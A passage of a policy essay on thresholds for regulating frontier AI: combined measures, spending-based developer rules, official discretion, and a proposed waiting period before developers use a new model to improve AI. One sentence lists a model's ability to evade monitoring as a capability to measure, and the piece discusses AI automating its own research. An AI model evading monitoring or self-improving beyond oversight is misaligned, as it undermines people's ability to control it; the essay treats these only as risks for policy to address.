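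Several measures together can be more accurate than one, depending on how the law combines them. Suppose that two measures each flag 80% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that applies only when both measures flag a model covers 64% of hazardous models and 1% of harmless ones, while a law that applies when either does covers 96% and 19%. In practice the errors overlap. For example, SB 53's main duties apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and a small company with a small but dangerous model falls below both.

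Transformer prefers an "either" rule, with a clause for models about as capable as those above the compute threshold, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what loss misses, but each would still need to be validated and updated separately, since combining unvalidated measures does not validate them.

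### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy writer and a Yale law professor, would make regulation depend on the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect that group to change much more slowly than the models do, so legislators would rarely have to revise the $1 billion threshold. They compare AI with banking and insurance, where products change quickly and US regulators mostly supervise the company, rather than with drugs, which change slowly and which regulators approve one at a time.

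Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or run hundreds of small models together on a task that none could do alone. A rule that applies to the developer can cover such cases.

A rule for companies also avoids difficult questions about counting. With a compute threshold, officials must decide whether to count training that failed and restarted, or the computing used by a released model that keeps learning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed answers, such as leaving out discarded branches of training, would let developers omit large parts of their work. Under a rule for companies, nobody would have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any of its models.

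Caputo (2025) argues that compute rules have a similar advantage, because they put the burden on large companies that can bear it, but expects this advantage to weaken as pretraining stops driving progress. A spending threshold would preserve it. Anthropic, for example, almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on research, so a threshold at that level would cover its models however little compute they took to train. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have partly achieved this by extending a company's duties to its smaller models.

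A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers any such attempt would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, but concede that they have no very good solution. DeepSeek's R1, which took about a twenty-fifth of 10^26 operations to train, shows how little computing a strong model can need once others have led the way.

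The $1 billion figure only has to identify the leading developers, and officials can check whether it does so without knowing how dangerous any model is. That is easier than marking where danger begins, and there is no more evidence for using $1 billion for that purpose than for using 10^26.

### Leaving the decision to officials

Officials could also judge each model as it appears instead of setting a numerical threshold. Developers would then have no threshold to design a model to fall just below, and no figure would go out of date. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) accepts compute as a workable proxy for now but wants federal officials to be able to designate models by capability.

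ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes a US administration that is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers cannot plan around criteria they have not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. Some discretion is probably unavoidable, however. Lifland (2026) sees no way to avoid contested decisions while risk assessment is so undeveloped. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, he would still rather have the government make those decisions than the companies. A law can limit the discretion by using a number to decide which models officials examine, and by requiring officials to publish reasons for what they do next.

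### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a federal law that combines official discretion with a new numerical limit. It includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) summary of the essay, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

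The case for acting early is strong here. No model has yet built its successor without human help, so nobody can validate a threshold against past cases, and Amodei thinks models may soon be able to. The duty is also much lighter than a ban. After a false alarm, a developer would have to do its research with the previous model for two or three months, which would set the developer back in a close race but is reversible.

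The trigger is the weakest part. "Significantly greater" cannot go out of date as 10^26 did, but it is undefined, as is the almost identical phrase in Anthropic's policy. Suppose a gain of ten points on some capability scale counts as significant, and a developer trains five models, each four points better than the last. If each model is compared only with the one before it, none triggers a wait, though the fifth is 20 points above the starting model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) solves this problem by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait. The third model, 12 points above the starting model, would then trigger a new wait.

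Legislators may want to replace the phrase with a number, and pretraining loss is an obvious candidate. In another of Kaplan's comparisons, reported by 凤凰网科技, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's scale and GPT-4o scores 127. A trigger that required a clear fall in loss would have delayed GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, both of which score higher. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that loss was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

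The length of the wait is easy to measure. Under annawang's scheme, it starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. But little evidence supports choosing 60 or 90 days in particular. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long such a rule would postpone superintelligence. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Using the same project's model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The two estimates share most of their assumptions, so one does not confirm the other.

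Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces a delay of 126 days, about a third of a year. That is 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If this ratio keeps falling as the wait gets longer, a full year's delay would take a wait of six months or more.

The rule could also be hard to correct. The clause lets an agency lengthen the wait but has no provision for shortening it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, a state could lengthen a federal wait that was too short but could not shorten one that was too long.

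Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models and, according to Parekh, exempts safety and security work. Much research improves both safety and capability, so a similar exemption in law would give developers a reason to describe their work as safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to commercial pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and Lifland would rather pause AI research altogether and seek an agreement with China. If they are right about the danger, the proposal's main fault is that it does too little, and waiting for better evidence would make that worse.

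Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and the company could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing the day on which its testers found each serious problem in a new model. If they were still finding new problems on day 14, legislators would have a reason to set a longer wait and some idea of how much longer it should be.
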